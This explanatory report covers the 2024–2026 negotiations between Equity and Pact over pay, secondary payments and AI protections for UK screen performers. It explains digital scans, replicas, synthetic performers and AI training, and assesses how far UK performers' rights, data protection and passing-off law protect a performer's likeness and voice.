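# Equity, Pact and AI protections for UK film and television performers

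## Who Equity and Pact are and what they negotiate

Equity is the trade union for performers in the UK. Pact, the Producers Alliance for Cinema and Television, is the trade body that negotiates with Equity on behalf of most British film and television production companies. In January 2026 Pact made Equity an improved offer on protections against the misuse of artificial intelligence, and in November the two sides agreed a three-year deal that also covers pay and working conditions. *Equity secures AI protections for performers* (Creamer, 2026) reports that Equity recommended the deal and put it to almost 8,000 members. Voting closed at noon on 30 November 2026. If members accepted the deal, its terms will run from January 2027 to the end of 2029, according to *UK Equity Members Covered by Pact Film and TV Deals to Vote* (EconoTimes, 2026).

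### The two sides

Equity has nearly 50,000 members. Its page at the TUC, the national federation of trade unions, lists actors, singers, designers, stage managers, puppeteers, comedians and models among them. Fewer than one member in six has worked under the agreements with Pact since the last negotiation in 2021. Equity balloted all of these members in December 2025, and IBC, a broadcasting trade outlet, put their number at 7,732 actors, stunt performers and dancers. Paul W Fleming, the union's general secretary, signed Pact and Equity's *Pact Equity Cinema Films Agreement 2021* (2021), which still set the terms for cinema films when the present dispute began.

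John McVay signed the same document as chief executive of Pact, an association of the companies that hire performers. Pact's *Engaging in Collective Agreements & HR Issues* describes the association as the collective voice of independent producers in talks with both broadcasters and unions. Pact has separate agreements with Bectu (the union for crew), the Musicians' Union, the Writers' Guild and Directors UK.

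Fleming told Screen Daily that "90% of TV and film is made on these agreements" and that over three-quarters of the artists working on them belong to the union. Both figures come from Equity, which was in the middle of a dispute at the time. BroadwayWorld's *Performers Offered Better AI Protections After Ballot* (2026) describes the agreements' share of UK screen work less precisely, as the "vast majority".

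The Pact-Equity agreement also sets the minimum terms for contracts used by the American companies Apple, Netflix and Disney+, the trade magazine Televisual reported in June 2025. An American streamer that shoots a series in Britain therefore has a direct interest in what Pact concedes.

### How a Pact-Equity agreement works

Equity and Pact have separate agreements for television and films. The television agreement dates from 2019 and was updated in 2021, and the films agreement dates from April 2021. After its first year, the films agreement continues without renewal until the two sides amend it or one of them ends it with three months' notice, so it could still govern film sets in 2026.

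Each performer signs an individual contract with the producer, and the terms of the collective agreement automatically become part of it. A basic salary pays for the performer's time. On a cinema film, the minimum was £166 a day between 6 January and 5 April 2026, according to Pact's (2026) digest of rates. To show the film, the producer must also buy "uses", each priced as a percentage of the salary. Use in North American cinemas costs 30%, in cinemas in the rest of the world another 30%, on the main UK broadcast channels 12.5%, and on video on demand 75%. The full list of uses adds up to 280%. On a film with a budget of £3 million or more, the minimum for a day's work with every use included was £630.80. A stunt performer's minimum, also with use fees, was £687.

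Some of these payments cover a use for only a limited period. On the larger films, such as American studio pictures made in Britain, the 12.5% for UK broadcast channels covers four years from the first showing. For an actor on the minimum, the 12.5% comes to £20.75. After the four years, secondary payments begin. Performers receive these when a production is sold on or continues to be shown after its first period of use. On the larger films, 3.5% of what the distributor earns from the channels then goes into a pot for the cast. For video on demand, the initial payment lasts until wholesale receipts from home viewing reach about half the film's production budget, and the cast's share after that is 3%.

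A shorter use period is better for performers because they receive further payment sooner. EconoTimes gives the period for television work as 15 years, which the November deal would cut to 10.

Smaller British films usually give the cast 3% of any net profits instead. Both systems use a points formula to divide the money among the performers. Each performer receives up to five points for time worked and up to ten for salary, so even the highest-paid performer cannot have more than fifteen.

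Much of the rest concerns working conditions. The films agreement sets a ten-hour working day with an hour for lunch, and normally twelve hours' rest before the next call. It also has rules on travel, auditions and nude scenes, and performers must have the chance to negotiate a separate written consent for nude scenes. Disputes go through a fixed procedure that ends at a joint council of the two sides, and neither side may stop work or depart from normal working during the procedure.

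An individual contract can improve on these terms or take some away, and an agent with a sought-after client will make sure it improves on them. Under the films agreement, a producer and a performer may change most clauses by "special stipulation" if both agree in advance and the total fee, excluding use fees, stays at or above the minimum. Pact and Equity allow no such changes to a few terms, including holiday entitlement and the penalties for late payment and for cutting into rest periods.

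Equity regards the system as open to abuse. When the present talks began, the union complained that American streamers and studios were offering higher rates in return for carve-outs on matters such as availability, holiday pay and sick pay, according to *Equity and Pact Start Negotiations for New UK Artist Agreements* (2024), a blog post from the payroll company Entertainment Partners. Under the 2021 rules, a new clause on consent to digital copying could also be traded away in a well-paid contract, unless the two sides added it to the short list.

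### Whom the agreements cover

For television, Pact lists the people covered as actors, stunt performers and co-ordinators, dancers in choreographed work, and children from the age of ten, on productions made mainly for broadcast or subscription streaming. The films agreement adds singers, voice-over artists and "capture performers", whose movements and expressions a computer turns into a creature or an altered human figure. Capture performers are covered if the director directs them in a specific role and the capture includes the face.

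Background artists, also called supporting artists or extras, are the people who fill a street or a restaurant behind the actors. They fall outside both agreements when they do only that work. Pact has two separate agreements for them, one with the Film Artistes Association and one with Equity. The first applies within 40 miles of Charing Cross in central London. Pact describes the second as applying "within a 40-mile radius outside of Charing Cross", which presumably means everywhere beyond the 40 miles. The pay is lower. Universal Extras' *PACT Equity (Independent Television Productions) Rates of Pay for Artistes* (2026) lists a basic day rate of £114.39 from April 2026.

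Entertainment Partners expected the talks to affect supporting artists (extras) directly, and reported that Equity wanted AI protections for them too. According to Creamer, the November deal covers featured artists and stunt performers, and only they could vote on it. Any protection for an extra whom a production scans to fill out a crowd would have to come from the background agreements.

### Scans, replicas, synthetic performers and training

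The dispute depends on five terms that are easy to confuse. An actor playing a motorcycle courier in a thriller might have to fall off the bike in front of a crowd in one scene. Traditionally, a stunt double, who is a working performer and gets a fee, would do the fall. The films agreement lets a producer use another person, as hard to distinguish from the actor as is reasonable, in scenes that carry an undesirable risk and for retakes when the actor is not available.

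Suppose the producer instead asks the actor to stand in a ring of cameras for a *digital scan*, a detailed capture of a performer's face or body, made with cameras or sensors, from which a computer model can be built. The scan is only data at this stage, and the production may keep it as a precaution and never put it on screen.

If the effects team then animates the model so that the courier who goes over the handlebars has the actor's face and build, the result is a *digital replica*. This is a digital copy of a real performer's likeness or voice that can appear to give a performance the person did not give. The team could put the same replica at the back of the crowd, or have it speak a line the writers added after the actor went home. The stunt performer may lose a day's work at £687, and the actor may lose a day of retakes.

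The 2021 films agreement covers both scanning and replicas, but gives the actor little protection. It lists "cyberscanning", the recording of a static model, as an example of capture work for which a producer need not engage anyone on the agreement's terms. For replicas, a producer needs the performer's prior consent to use their likeness, including computer-generated imagery of it, for anything unconnected with the film. After the performer's death, the estate must give that consent. The requirement does not cover the film itself, or a prequel or sequel in which the performer also appears. Under this clause, the producer would need consent to put the digital courier into an unrelated film, but would need no separate permission for the fall from the motorbike.

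Even that much is uncertain on some of the biggest productions. Under one of the agreement's payment options, the producer owns the performance outright and may exploit it by any means and in any medium, and the likeness clause is "amended accordingly". The wording does not make clear how much of the consent survives this amendment. The Canary (2026) reported in June that the Equity-Pact agreement had no AI protections, which was slightly too strong a claim for films.

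Suppose the actor refuses to be scanned. The producer still has weeks of footage of her, with sound, and may be able to build the digital courier from that. A digital replica made from existing footage or recordings instead of a scan is called a *no-scan replica*. Refusing a scan doesn't prevent this, so rules that apply only to scanning would leave a large gap. The law firm Wiggin's *AI and the creative industries* (2026) notes that the US screen actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, has a contract with explicit protections for no-scan replicas.

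The producer might also replace the actor with a generated courier who has never existed. A *synthetic performer* is an artificially generated character that looks like a person but is not a copy of any identifiable performer. *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (Dalton, 2026) calls these characters "synthetic actors". Consent is of little use here, because there is no particular person whose permission the producer would need. The actor loses the job, so any protection has to limit when producers may use such characters or make them pay to do so. In practice, whether a character is a synthetic performer or a replica depends on recognition. If audiences could identify the invented courier as the actor, the producer would have made a replica of her, whatever the software was meant to do.

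*AI training* means using recordings or scans as data from which an AI model learns to generate new material. Our courier's scan and footage might go into such a model along with material from thousands of other performers, and the output may not look or sound like any of them. She could have agreed to one replica for one fall in one film and still have no say over this training. She might not even know about it. In the open letter to Pact that Televisual printed in June 2025, performers complained that they had no transparency about how productions recorded, stored and processed their performances, likenesses and personal data.

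## Scanning on set and what Equity asked for

### How a scan works

A body scan takes five minutes at most, according to a casting agency's guide, *Applications of scanning in film and television*, and the actor only has to stand still. Bertie Carvel, an actor in *The Crown* who sits on Equity's screen and new media committee, described the process in Sky News's *Actors vote for strike action over AI concerns* (2025). The actor enters a studio or a mobile pod, in his case sometimes in a muddy field on location, and hundreds of cameras on every side take thousands of pictures within seconds. Operators sometimes scan the head or hands separately in finer detail.

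Software then finds the same points on the body in many overlapping photographs and calculates where each point lies in space. This technique, photogrammetry, produces a mesh, a digital surface made of small flat shapes. The photographs also supply the colour and texture of the skin.

Some rigs record much more. Clear Angle Studios, a London scanning company, has spheres called Dorothy, each with 76 cameras and 1,500 lights, which capture an actor down to just below the shoulders. One is at Pinewood Studios, near London, and another travels to productions. In *Clear Angle Studios*, a 2025 advertisement feature in Definition, co-founder Dominic Ridley says the company captures faces in "pore-level detail". The cameras shoot about 16 frames a second for a still model, and 96 frames a second for "4D" capture, in which the actor performs inside the sphere.

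A still scan contains no acting, so an animator has to add the movement, either by hand or from a recording of the actor or somebody else. According to Scientific American, effects artists can then place the figure in a digital landscape and give it dialogue, at which point the scan has become a digital replica. A 4D recording already contains a performance, so it is more likely to count as capture work under the 2021 films agreement. The five-minute scan in the muddy field has weaker protection, even though effects artists can make the resulting model do almost anything.

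### What producers use scans for

Pact told Screen Daily in December 2025 that most productions don't scan their cast. It said that scanning had been used in effects-heavy work since long before generative AI, most commonly for editing. It also said that producers tell the cast when and why they are scanning them, and follow the law on storing the data. The statement included no figures, so it's hard to know what share of productions do scan their cast.

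Many of the documented uses are undramatic. The visual effects artist Christian Bull says that for the Netflix series *Half Bad*, his team lined up digital versions of the actors' heads with the filmed actors as they moved, then covered the faces with ice or tore them apart. The actors had still played the scenes. In Definition (2025), Clear Angle says that Demi Moore's film *The Substance* combined scans of the prosthetics with a performance Moore gave inside Dorothy, so audiences watched her own acting even when everything on screen was digital. The company says this kind of work supplements real performances and doesn't replace them. It sells scans, but its description seems fair for these two productions.

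Producers also value scanning because it lets them put off decisions. For a recent Superman film, the effects company Framestore needed a two-minute hologram message from the hero's parents, which plays five times at different sizes. The crew did not know in advance which angles the director would want, so they recorded the actors volumetrically, meaning from all sides at once, and could choose the angle afterwards. In VFX Voice's *Volumetric humans continue to evolve*, Framestore's Kevin Sears says that motion control, in which a computer repeats an exact camera move, would have taken longer and locked them into that move. A producer who keeps an actor's scan has some of the same freedom to decide later what the actor's body will do, and this worries performers.

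Ridley describes scanning the stunt performer and then the lead actor, so that an effects house can put the actor's face on the stunt performer's body. This is quicker than building and animating a digital face from scratch, and the stunt performer still gets the job.

Entertainment Partners also lists quick, cheap retakes among the benefits of replicas, along with altering an actor's image so that the actor seems to speak another language. A replica can fill a gap in continuity after the set is gone and the actor has changed their hair for another job. The actor's fee is probably the smaller part of the saving, since a reshoot also needs a crew and a location.

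Scanning most obviously competes with paid work in crowd scenes. Productions have long copied and pasted footage of a few extras to fill a stadium, a method called crowd tiling. Videomaker's *Background actors worry studios will replace them with body scans* describes how the American series *WandaVision* went further during the pandemic by scanning extras. Alexandria Rubalcaba had worked on it for four weeks when the production sent her and many other extras to a trailer, where a camera rig recorded their faces and bodies in different positions and with different expressions. Extras filmed for tiling appear in the scene they came to work on, but a production could put scanned extras into any scene. At the basic British rate of £114.39, a crowd of 300 costs about £34,000 a day before food and costumes, so productions have an obvious financial incentive to use scans instead.

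### What performers complain about

Performers who have spoken publicly complain that they agree to scans under pressure and don't know where the data goes. Few of them object to visual effects as such. Hugh Bonneville, for example, said technology could enhance film and television so long as it never replaced performers.

In October 2025, Olivia Williams, who appeared in *The Crown* and *Dune: Prophecy*, said productions regularly pressed her and other actors to stand in front of banks of cameras, with few guarantees about how the scans would later be used (Savage, 2025, *Actors demand control of body scan data amid growing fears over AI*). She said actors were usually told the scan was necessary "if you want to be in the scene". Carvel said actors agree "because producers will say, unless you do this, we won't give you the job".

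Equity's report *Stop AI Stealing the Show* (2023) quotes an anonymous performer on a large production who, after signing non-disclosure agreements, had to have a body scan for visual effects without any explanation of what this really meant. Another had taken part in a recording session that turned out to be for voice synthesis. Performers in this position can't easily refuse, because they have already taken the job. SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, obtained a rule requiring 48 hours' notice of a scan, which at least gives performers time to call an agent. Its *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024) explains the rule to members.

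In The Canary's *Harriet Walter, Hugh Bonneville, Adrian Lester back Equity AI campaign* (2025), Adrian Lester said he knew from decades on sets how hard it was for "young and early career performers" to question a scan. He concluded that everyone needed minimum protections in the contract. This is the best argument for dealing with scans through a union, because a star's agent can write limits on scanning into an individual contract, but a newcomer who asks for the same may lose the part.

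An open letter about child voice actors in June 2026 illustrates this weakness. In it, the Agents of Young Performers Association said that a major studio, which owns an international children's franchise, was refusing to remove an AI clause from its contracts for a long-running animated series. *UK Agents and Actors Rally Against AI Clauses in Contracts* (Knapp, 2026) reports that more than 900 people signed. The association argued that a child's voice should not become a "permanent commercial asset" before the child is old enough to decide. The letter did not name the studio, and only the agents' side is public. Still, even professional agents could not get the clause removed for these children. The Pact-Equity television agreement would not help the youngest of them, since it covers children only from the age of ten.

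Williams proposed that actors should control scans as they control nude scenes, through a "nudity rider", a contract attachment in which the performer consents in advance to particular nudity. SAG-AFTRA's *Quick guide scenes involving nudity and simulated sex* advises that the rider should describe what the performer will do, which parts of the body will be visible and how the scene will look in the finished picture. Under her proposal, a production could use a scan only in the scene for which it was made and would have to delete every copy after the edit.

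The idea should be familiar to producers, because a 2004 Pact-Equity agreement already had terms on nudity and simulated sex scenes (Wilkins, 2020, *Directors UK introduces its Directing Nudity and Simulated Sex Guidelines*). But if producers had to delete scans after the edit, they couldn't use them for late retakes or a sequel. Effects work also often continues after the editor has finished, so the deadline would probably have to move. The deletion rule would be harder to enforce than a nudity rider, because viewers can see whether a scene kept to its rider, but an actor can't tell whether a copy of a scan survives on an effects company's server. The rule also wouldn't cover replicas made without a scan.

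### How far the two accounts conflict

In their open letter of June 2025, Equity members said that productions had scanned "thousands of performers" on set without their informed consent. Pact says that most productions don't scan, and that those that do tell people why. Both statements could be true. A few productions with large casts could account for thousands of scans. An actor who is told "it's for visual effects" knows the purpose of the scan, but not how long the company will keep the data or who else may have it. The actor would need to know those things too for consent to be usefully informed. Neither side has published the figures needed to settle the remaining disagreement.

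There is even less evidence on the performers' largest fear, that companies will use scans to train AI models that later replace them. Equity said in December 2025 that it had no evidence of this, according to *UK Actors Vote Overwhelmingly to Refuse On-Set Digital Scans*, a summary by the aggregator Particle.news that should be treated with some caution. Ridley lists "training data" among the things Dorothy can capture, though he adds that his company doesn't use AI itself. This suggests there is a market for training data from faces, but it doesn't show that anyone has taken such data from scans of actors made for a film. Equity was asking for a rule against something that might happen, and Pact likewise called the demand "future-facing".

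In the autumn of 2025 Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actor", first appeared at the Zurich film festival in a comic sketch called *AI Commissioner*. A Guardian editorial (2025) reported that Emily Blunt called Norwood "terrifying" and that SAG-AFTRA accused her makers of putting performers' livelihoods at risk. A right to refuse scans would not have prevented Norwood's creation, because she is a synthetic performer. She mattered to the British dispute mainly because she made the possible result of AI training easy to picture. Carvel made the same connection when he said that scanning contributed "almost inevitably to my own obsolescence".

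### Equity's survey of its members

In October 2026, a survey of more than 2,100 Equity members found that 91% supported a personality right, a proposed legal right to control the use of one's own likeness and voice (Equity, 2026). Among those whose voice or likeness had been digitally captured, only 13% were confident that they would be told about later uses and be happy with them. The survey also found that 48% earned under £10,000 a year from performance-related work, and 62% had to work outside the industry to pay their bills. People in that position will find it hard to turn down a job over a scan, which supports Lester's point.

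A union's survey of its own members is good evidence of what the respondents think, but weaker evidence of what everyone else thinks. A random sample of 2,100 people would have a margin of error of about two percentage points, but members who answer a union survey are likely to be more engaged than the rest, and a large sample doesn't correct for that. The respondents, roughly 4% of the membership, included comedians, designers, directors and stage managers, many of whom may never have worked on a film set. Equity also described the right as a way to "tackle artificial intelligence (AI) exploitation". If the questionnaire used similar words, respondents would have had little reason to answer no.

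Even so, this kind of bias is unlikely to explain all of a 91% majority, and Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026) reports that, by Equity's count, over 5,000 members signed a letter seeking the same right a month later. The 13% figure needs more care because it comes from a smaller group and measures confidence. A performer may lack confidence because a company misused a recording, or because nobody ever said what would happen to it. The second explanation fits the testimony better. Finding out how often producers actually reuse scans would require checking contracts and storage records, which the producers and their suppliers hold.

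### The claim of 2024

Equity started collecting members' demands at the beginning of 2024 and submitted its claim to Pact that summer. The trade outlet Deadline reported the contents in *Equity demands revealed*, and Flip the Media retold them in detail. There were five demands:

- **Pay:** a rise of about 7% for films in the first year and at least 5% in the second. For television, the two sides had already agreed rises up to 2026.
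- **Secondary payments:** money for performers according to how long a platform licenses a show. The American union had won bonuses for shows with many viewers. Under Equity's model, the cast of a little-watched series that stays on a service for years would also benefit.
- **AI:** regulation of generative AI in production, with clear protections for members.
- **Casting:** binding rules on self-tapes, the audition videos that actors record at home.
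- **Fair contracts:** an end to the misuse of special stipulations, and suitable hair and make-up for performers of all ethnicities.

AI was one of five demands, and it apparently annoyed members less than special stipulations, which they called their "biggest bugbear". The AI demand covered matters such as cloning an actor's face for use in another show, and it distinguished between kinds of performer, including dubbing and supporting artists. The distinction makes sense because a German dubbing actor may lose work if software can make the original actor appear to speak German, even though nobody has scanned or copied her. Deadline (2025) reported that Equity used the new SAG-AFTRA contracts as a partial blueprint. Equity summed up its principles as explicit consent, transparent terms and fair pay for use.

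Producers seemed relaxed about AI at first. *Union talks hit Britain*, a Deadline report from before the talks began, described Pact as receptive on the issue. One producer told Deadline that most colleagues did not want to create synthetic actors and wanted "artistic performance". The producer favoured keeping a "watching brief" on the technology with Equity. Fleming called relations with Pact strong. The two sides planned to meet every fortnight and finish by the end of September 2024, but they took until November 2026, when Creamer reported the deal.

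The streamers Netflix, Disney, Apple and Sky have usually dealt with Equity through "side letters", which add a premium to the Pact terms, about 25% in Netflix's case. Fleming expected the demand on special stipulations to cause more trouble with the streamers than with Pact. All four declined to tell Deadline whether they would join the talks themselves.

### From the open letter to December 2025

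By June 2025, a year after Equity submitted its claim, Pact had made no counterproposal on AI. Performers then published the open letter, timed for a meeting between the two sides on 25 June. It had 1,472 signatures when Televisual printed it, including Tamsin Greig, Alan Davies, Emma D'Arcy and Nicola Walker. Greig called the lack of explicit protections in contracts "completely untenable". At most about a fifth of the Equity members who had worked under the Pact agreements since 2021 had signed the letter by then.

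The letter's signatories called AI training a "red line" and said they would not accept a deal without key protections on the use of their data, both for training and for AI-generated performances. This made it hard for Equity's negotiators to accept a deal that only covered replicas.

Pact made an offer in the following months. By early December, Equity was reporting "significant progress" on digital replicas and synthetic performers (The Canary, *Equity to ballot members over use of artificial intelligence*, 2025). The statement is fairly credible, though vague, because Equity was asking its members to threaten action at the time and so had good reason to play down Pact's concessions. Max Rumney of Pact also called the talks "constructive" in *Equity Conducting Indicative Ballot of Members Over AI* (Rumney, 2025), but the two sides had not signed anything.

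Equity and Pact had still not agreed on AI training or on royalties, on which Fleming wanted "significant movement". Pact said it had offered AI terms consistent with those in other countries, and that Equity wanted to go beyond safeguards "already proven to protect actors around the world". It said it was difficult to agree such terms while the future was so uncertain, and promised to keep talking as the technology developed. Fleming wanted to build on the American terms, which were by then two years old. He asked why performers should consent to a scan if producers could not guarantee what would happen to it afterwards. On 4 December, Equity began asking its film and television members whether they would refuse to be scanned.

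## What UK law gives a performer over face, voice and recordings

UK law gives nobody a general right over their own face or voice. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, presented to Parliament on 18 March 2026, describes the law as a "patchwork of protections". An actor who objects to a digital replica has to find an existing protection that covers her case, and often there isn't one.

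The collective agreement is important because, where the law sets no rule, a producer and a performer can agree almost anything, and a newcomer usually signs what the producer offers. If Equity and Pact agree a clause on replicas, it becomes part of the performer's contract, and she only has to show that the producer broke it. She doesn't have to be famous, own any copyright or prove that anybody copied a recording. But a contract binds only the people who make it, so she needs the general law against a stranger who clones her voice at home.

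### Performers' rights

Section 182 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 requires anyone who records a live performance to have the performer's consent. Section 182A extends this to copies of the whole recording or any substantial part, even a copy that exists only for a moment. Section 183 covers people who show or play a recording made without consent. Acting, dancing, singing, recitation and variety acts count as performances, and the performer need not be well known or paid. For film and television, the rights last 50 years from the end of the year of the performance. If a recording is released during that time, the 50 years run from the end of the year of release.

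The performer can sue to enforce these rights if she still holds them. The government has anecdotal evidence that performers often transfer them to the producer or director. According to Inquisitr, John Enser, a media lawyer at the firm CMS, said that anyone who used an actor's voice for a deepfake had "probably infringed someone's IP rights", but that a film studio might hold those rights instead of the actor. The performer may not own the copyright either. The producer and principal director are the first owners of a film's copyright, and a photographer is the first owner of a photograph's. An actor photographed by a ring of cameras is therefore unlikely to own the copyright in the pictures of her body.

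It is also doubtful whether a still scan counts as a performance, because the actor only stands there and the Act protects drama, music, recitation and variety acts. A 4D capture, in which she acts inside the sphere, is much more likely to qualify.

The largest gap is imitation. Performers' rights cover the recording of a performance, not its style or content. If software generates a new performance by a replica, the government thinks the performer is unlikely to be able to rely on these rights, because the output doesn't contain the protected performance. *Do deepfakes, digital replicas and human digital twins justify personality rights?* (Bosher, 2026) reaches the same conclusion. It cites Mathilde Pavis, a lawyer and academic specialising in digital cloning, who believes that the AI systems behind deepfakes do not copy recordings of performances at all.

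Pavis's view seems right for the finished clip but less certain for the steps before it. Cloning a voice normally means feeding recordings of it into software, and Section 182A covers even momentary copies. A performer who still held her rights might have a claim over that step if it took place in the UK, but she would have to prove it, and developers don't have to disclose what they used. In a copyright case on similar issues, the picture agency Getty Images dropped its main infringement claim against the developer Stability AI at trial, and the judge found no secondary infringement.

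Performers also have "moral rights", which they can waive but not transfer. These include a right to be named and a right to object to a distortion that harms the performer's reputation. The second right would help against a degrading replica, but Bosher points out that UK law gives moral rights for live performances and sound recordings, not for performances in films and television programmes. The Beijing Treaty on Audiovisual Performances, which the UK signed in 2013 but has still not put into effect, would fill that gap. The treaty has no specific provisions on deepfakes, so even if the UK put it into effect, an actor would have to argue that a replica distorts a performance she actually gave.

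### Data protection and access requests

Scans and voice recordings of an identifiable actor are personal data. Under the UK version of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a lawful reason to hold such data, has to tell her how it will use the data, and generally can't reuse it for an incompatible purpose. She can object to its use or ask the company to correct or erase it. Unlike performers' rights, these rights stay with her whatever she signs. She can go to court or complain to the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office.

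Data protection law is the best protection a scanned performer has, but it has limits too. Consent is only one of several lawful reasons for using data, and a producer may be able to argue that it needs the scan to carry out the contract. Bosher thinks biometric data probably counts as sensitive, which would bring in stricter rules. But those rules apply to biometric data used to identify a person, and an effects company scans a face to animate it. The law firm Macfarlanes concludes in *Protect yourself at all times* that data protection law gives no clear-cut basis for stopping someone from making a replica or using it commercially.

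Enforcement is weak as well. Equity told the government that the courts were not properly enforcing performers' data rights, and the British Equity Collecting Society (BECS), which represents actors and other screen performers, said the regulator needed adequate resources. Actors may also hesitate to send a formal complaint if they hope to work for a producer again.

She can start more cheaply with a *subject access request*, asking an organisation for the data it holds about her. The organisation normally has a month to supply a copy, and must explain why it has the data, who has received it and how long it expects to keep it. Scanned performers complain that nobody tells them these things. A celebrity and the most junior employee have the same right to ask, as the law firm Ropes & Gray notes in *Three lessons from the latest celebrity DSAR*.

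During its talks with Pact, Equity threatened to use this individual right collectively. It warned technology companies and producers that it would coordinate access requests on a large scale if they used members' faces or voices in AI content without consent, according to Digital Watch's *UK actors' union demands rights as AI uses performers' likenesses without consent*. A company may be able to answer one request in a few hours, but thousands would force it to search its files repeatedly. Any performer who found that the company held her data when it shouldn't would also have some basis for a legal claim.

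Fleming has said that the requests made companies readier to discuss payment. He ran the campaign, so this isn't independent evidence, and companies had other reasons to negotiate. His explanation is still plausible, because a single agreement with a union could cost less than thousands of searches. However, a company can refuse requests that are "manifestly unfounded or excessive", and might argue that an organised campaign fits that description. Even if a company answers a request, the answer doesn't stop anybody from using a replica.

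### Passing off

*Passing off* is a claim against a business that misleads the public about where its goods or services come from. The claimant must show that she has goodwill or a reputation, that the defendant made a misrepresentation likely to mislead consumers, and that the misrepresentation damaged her.

Celebrities have used the law of passing off to protect their images. In *Irvine v Talksport* (2002), a radio station had altered a photograph of the racing driver Eddie Irvine so that he seemed to be holding one of its branded radios instead of a phone. He won because the picture implied that he endorsed the station. Rihanna won against Topshop in 2013 over a T-shirt with her face on it. The court said that English law has no image right, but found that shoppers in a leading fashion chain could reasonably think she had approved the shirt. Members of ABBA had earlier failed to get an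 injunction against a company that sold merchandise with their pictures, because the court saw no confusion.

Most Equity members would struggle to pass the first part of the test because few people know their names. A famous actor may fail the second part. Bosher gives the example of *Deep Fake Neighbour Wars*, a television comedy in which performers wore celebrities' digital faces. The audience knew this, so nobody was misled. The government says it is unclear whether an unauthorised song with an AI label would count as a misrepresentation, which suggests that labelling a clone could be enough to weaken a performer's claim. No UK court has yet applied passing off to a digital replica.

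Other laws help in narrower situations. An actor can try to register a clip of her voice as a trade mark, but this mainly protects the words in the clip. A defamation claim requires serious harm to reputation. Since 6 February 2026 it has been a crime to create a sexually explicit deepfake of someone without consent, as well as to share one, but this does not cover non-sexual replicas, such as one used for a stunt.

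### Three test cases

If the producer reuses the motorcycle courier actor's scan in a sequel, data protection law gives her the best argument, because she can say the company collected the scan for one film. The producer has a good answer if her contract mentioned sequels. Performers' rights may not cover a still scan, and she has probably transferred them anyway. Passing off would help only if she had a reputation and audiences wrongly believed she had taken part. The 2021 films agreement can protect her better than any of these laws, because its likeness clause normally requires her consent unless she also appears in the sequel.

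If a company imitates a performer's voice without copying any recording, perhaps by training software on an impressionist, performers' rights and copyright don't apply because nothing of hers has been copied. Data protection law may not apply either, unless the company attaches her name to the voice or otherwise holds information about her. Her remaining option is a claim for passing off, which would have almost no chance if she were a little-known audiobook narrator but might work for Stephen Fry, whose voice a documentary imitated with AI without his permission.

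In practice, most clones begin with recordings, so whoever holds the rights in those recordings can at least complain about the copying. Enforcing those rights is difficult even for large companies with legal departments. Warner Music and Sony Music told the government that people had uploaded several thousand unauthorised voice clones of their artists to streaming services, and that takedown notices had had mixed success.

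In the last case, a studio generates a courier who is not meant to be anyone in particular but looks very like our actor. The resemblance alone does not infringe any of the rights above. She could send the studio an access request asking whether it holds pictures of her, but if another company built the model from millions of images, the studio may truthfully reply that it has none. For passing off, viewers would have to believe that she had taken part or given her approval, so she may have no claim even if she loses work to the character.

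### The government's report and the late consultation

The government accepts much of this criticism, conceding in its March report that existing protections don't give most people "meaningful control of their image or voice" or realistic remedies. It proposes to explore several options, including a personality right, but doesn't commit to any of them, and the report doesn't change the law.

The report followed a public consultation on copyright and AI, in which many respondents wanted stronger protection for image and voice but disagreed about its form. Equity asked for new image rights along with updated performers' rights and moral rights. Pact advised against new legislation and called instead for robust transparency about how developers train AI models. This was compatible with its resistance to Equity's own demand on AI training, because transparency rules would apply to AI developers,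 while a clause in the collective agreement would bind Pact's members.

It is harder to tell how satisfied producers are with the present law. In their written answers, film and television producers generally called it sufficient if properly enforced. But the government also records that in its meetings with creators, rights holders and trade bodies, including those for production companies, all the representatives argued that current legislation was insufficient. The production trade bodies may have had different gaps in mind, such as how to exploit replicas commercially.

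On the day of the report, the government promised a separate consultation on digital replicas "in the summer" in a ministerial statement on the UK Parliament website. It repeated the plan in its reply to a House of Lords committee, which SCL's *Committee publishes government response to AI and copyright report* (2026) summarised in May. On 28 August more than 80 people from the industry, including Nicola Coughlan, Matt Lucas and Hugh Bonneville, launched "Save Our Voices Now", a campaign against voice cloning (ATDb, *Nicola Coughlan, Matt Lucas, Hugh Bonneville and More Back Campaign Against AI*, 2026). A few days later the government said it would consult. *UK govt to consult on AI digital replicas after actors call for* (Figueiredo, 2026) linked the announcement to sustained pressure from the entertainment industry. That pressure may have affected the timing, but the government had promised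 the consultation more than five months earlier.

No consultation began over the summer. At the end of November, the culture department said one would begin before the end of the year, according to Inquisitr, whose newsroom produces its stories with AI tools. A consultation only gathers views, so legislation would take considerably longer. BECS welcomed the government's interest in a new right but criticised its "wait and see" approach, warning that delay could harm performers' livelihoods.

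### The case for a personality right

Equity's proposal would cover physical appearance, voice, mannerisms and movement. Professional performers would have a property right, which they could license for agreed uses and periods. Everyone could object to unauthorised replicas and false attribution. In a statement that Equity (2026) published on 30 September, Fleming said that performers were especially exposed because recordings of their work are so widely available, but that the risks applied to everyone.

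The main argument for such a right is that it would protect the person instead of a particular recording. The narrator could object to someone imitating her voice without showing that anyone had copied a file, fooled an audience or damaged a famous name. She could also use the right against people who have no contract with her. Bosher adds that a law about likeness should stay useful for longer than a law about deepfakes, since the technology will keep changing. She proposes a right that arises automatically, lasts until 70 years after death and has exceptions for uses such as criticism and quotation. Noizii's *UK Petition Launched for Personality Rights Protection* (2026) reports that Bosher launched a petition for personality rights in December 2026. The law firm Mills & Reeve had already begun its own campaign for a standalone law, which Business Quarter's *Deepfake campaign demands stronger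 identity rights* (2026) covered in November.

The open letter that Equity organised that month overstates the problem when it says of replicas that "there are no protections in place" (full text in Megaphone UK's *Protect Performers*). Enser's phrase, "no direct protections", is more accurate.

Opponents worry most about free expression. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the American studios, told the government that even a narrow law could discourage storytelling and parody. A film about a living politician, for example, has to imitate the politician. Americans are having the same argument over the NO FAKES Act, a bill that would give everyone a licensable right in their voice and likeness. A Senate committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026, although free speech groups had asked it not to, according to CMS's *The War on Digital Replicas* (2026).

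Exceptions can meet much of this objection. A Danish proposal exempts satire, parody and social criticism, unless the imitation is misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or interests. But a broadcaster can't always know whether a court will accept a sketch as parody, so a cautious one may drop it. The synthetic courier is a similarly difficult case. If the right covered every strong resemblance, an actor might object to a character whose makers had never heard of her, but she would often be unable to get the evidence if she had to prove copying.

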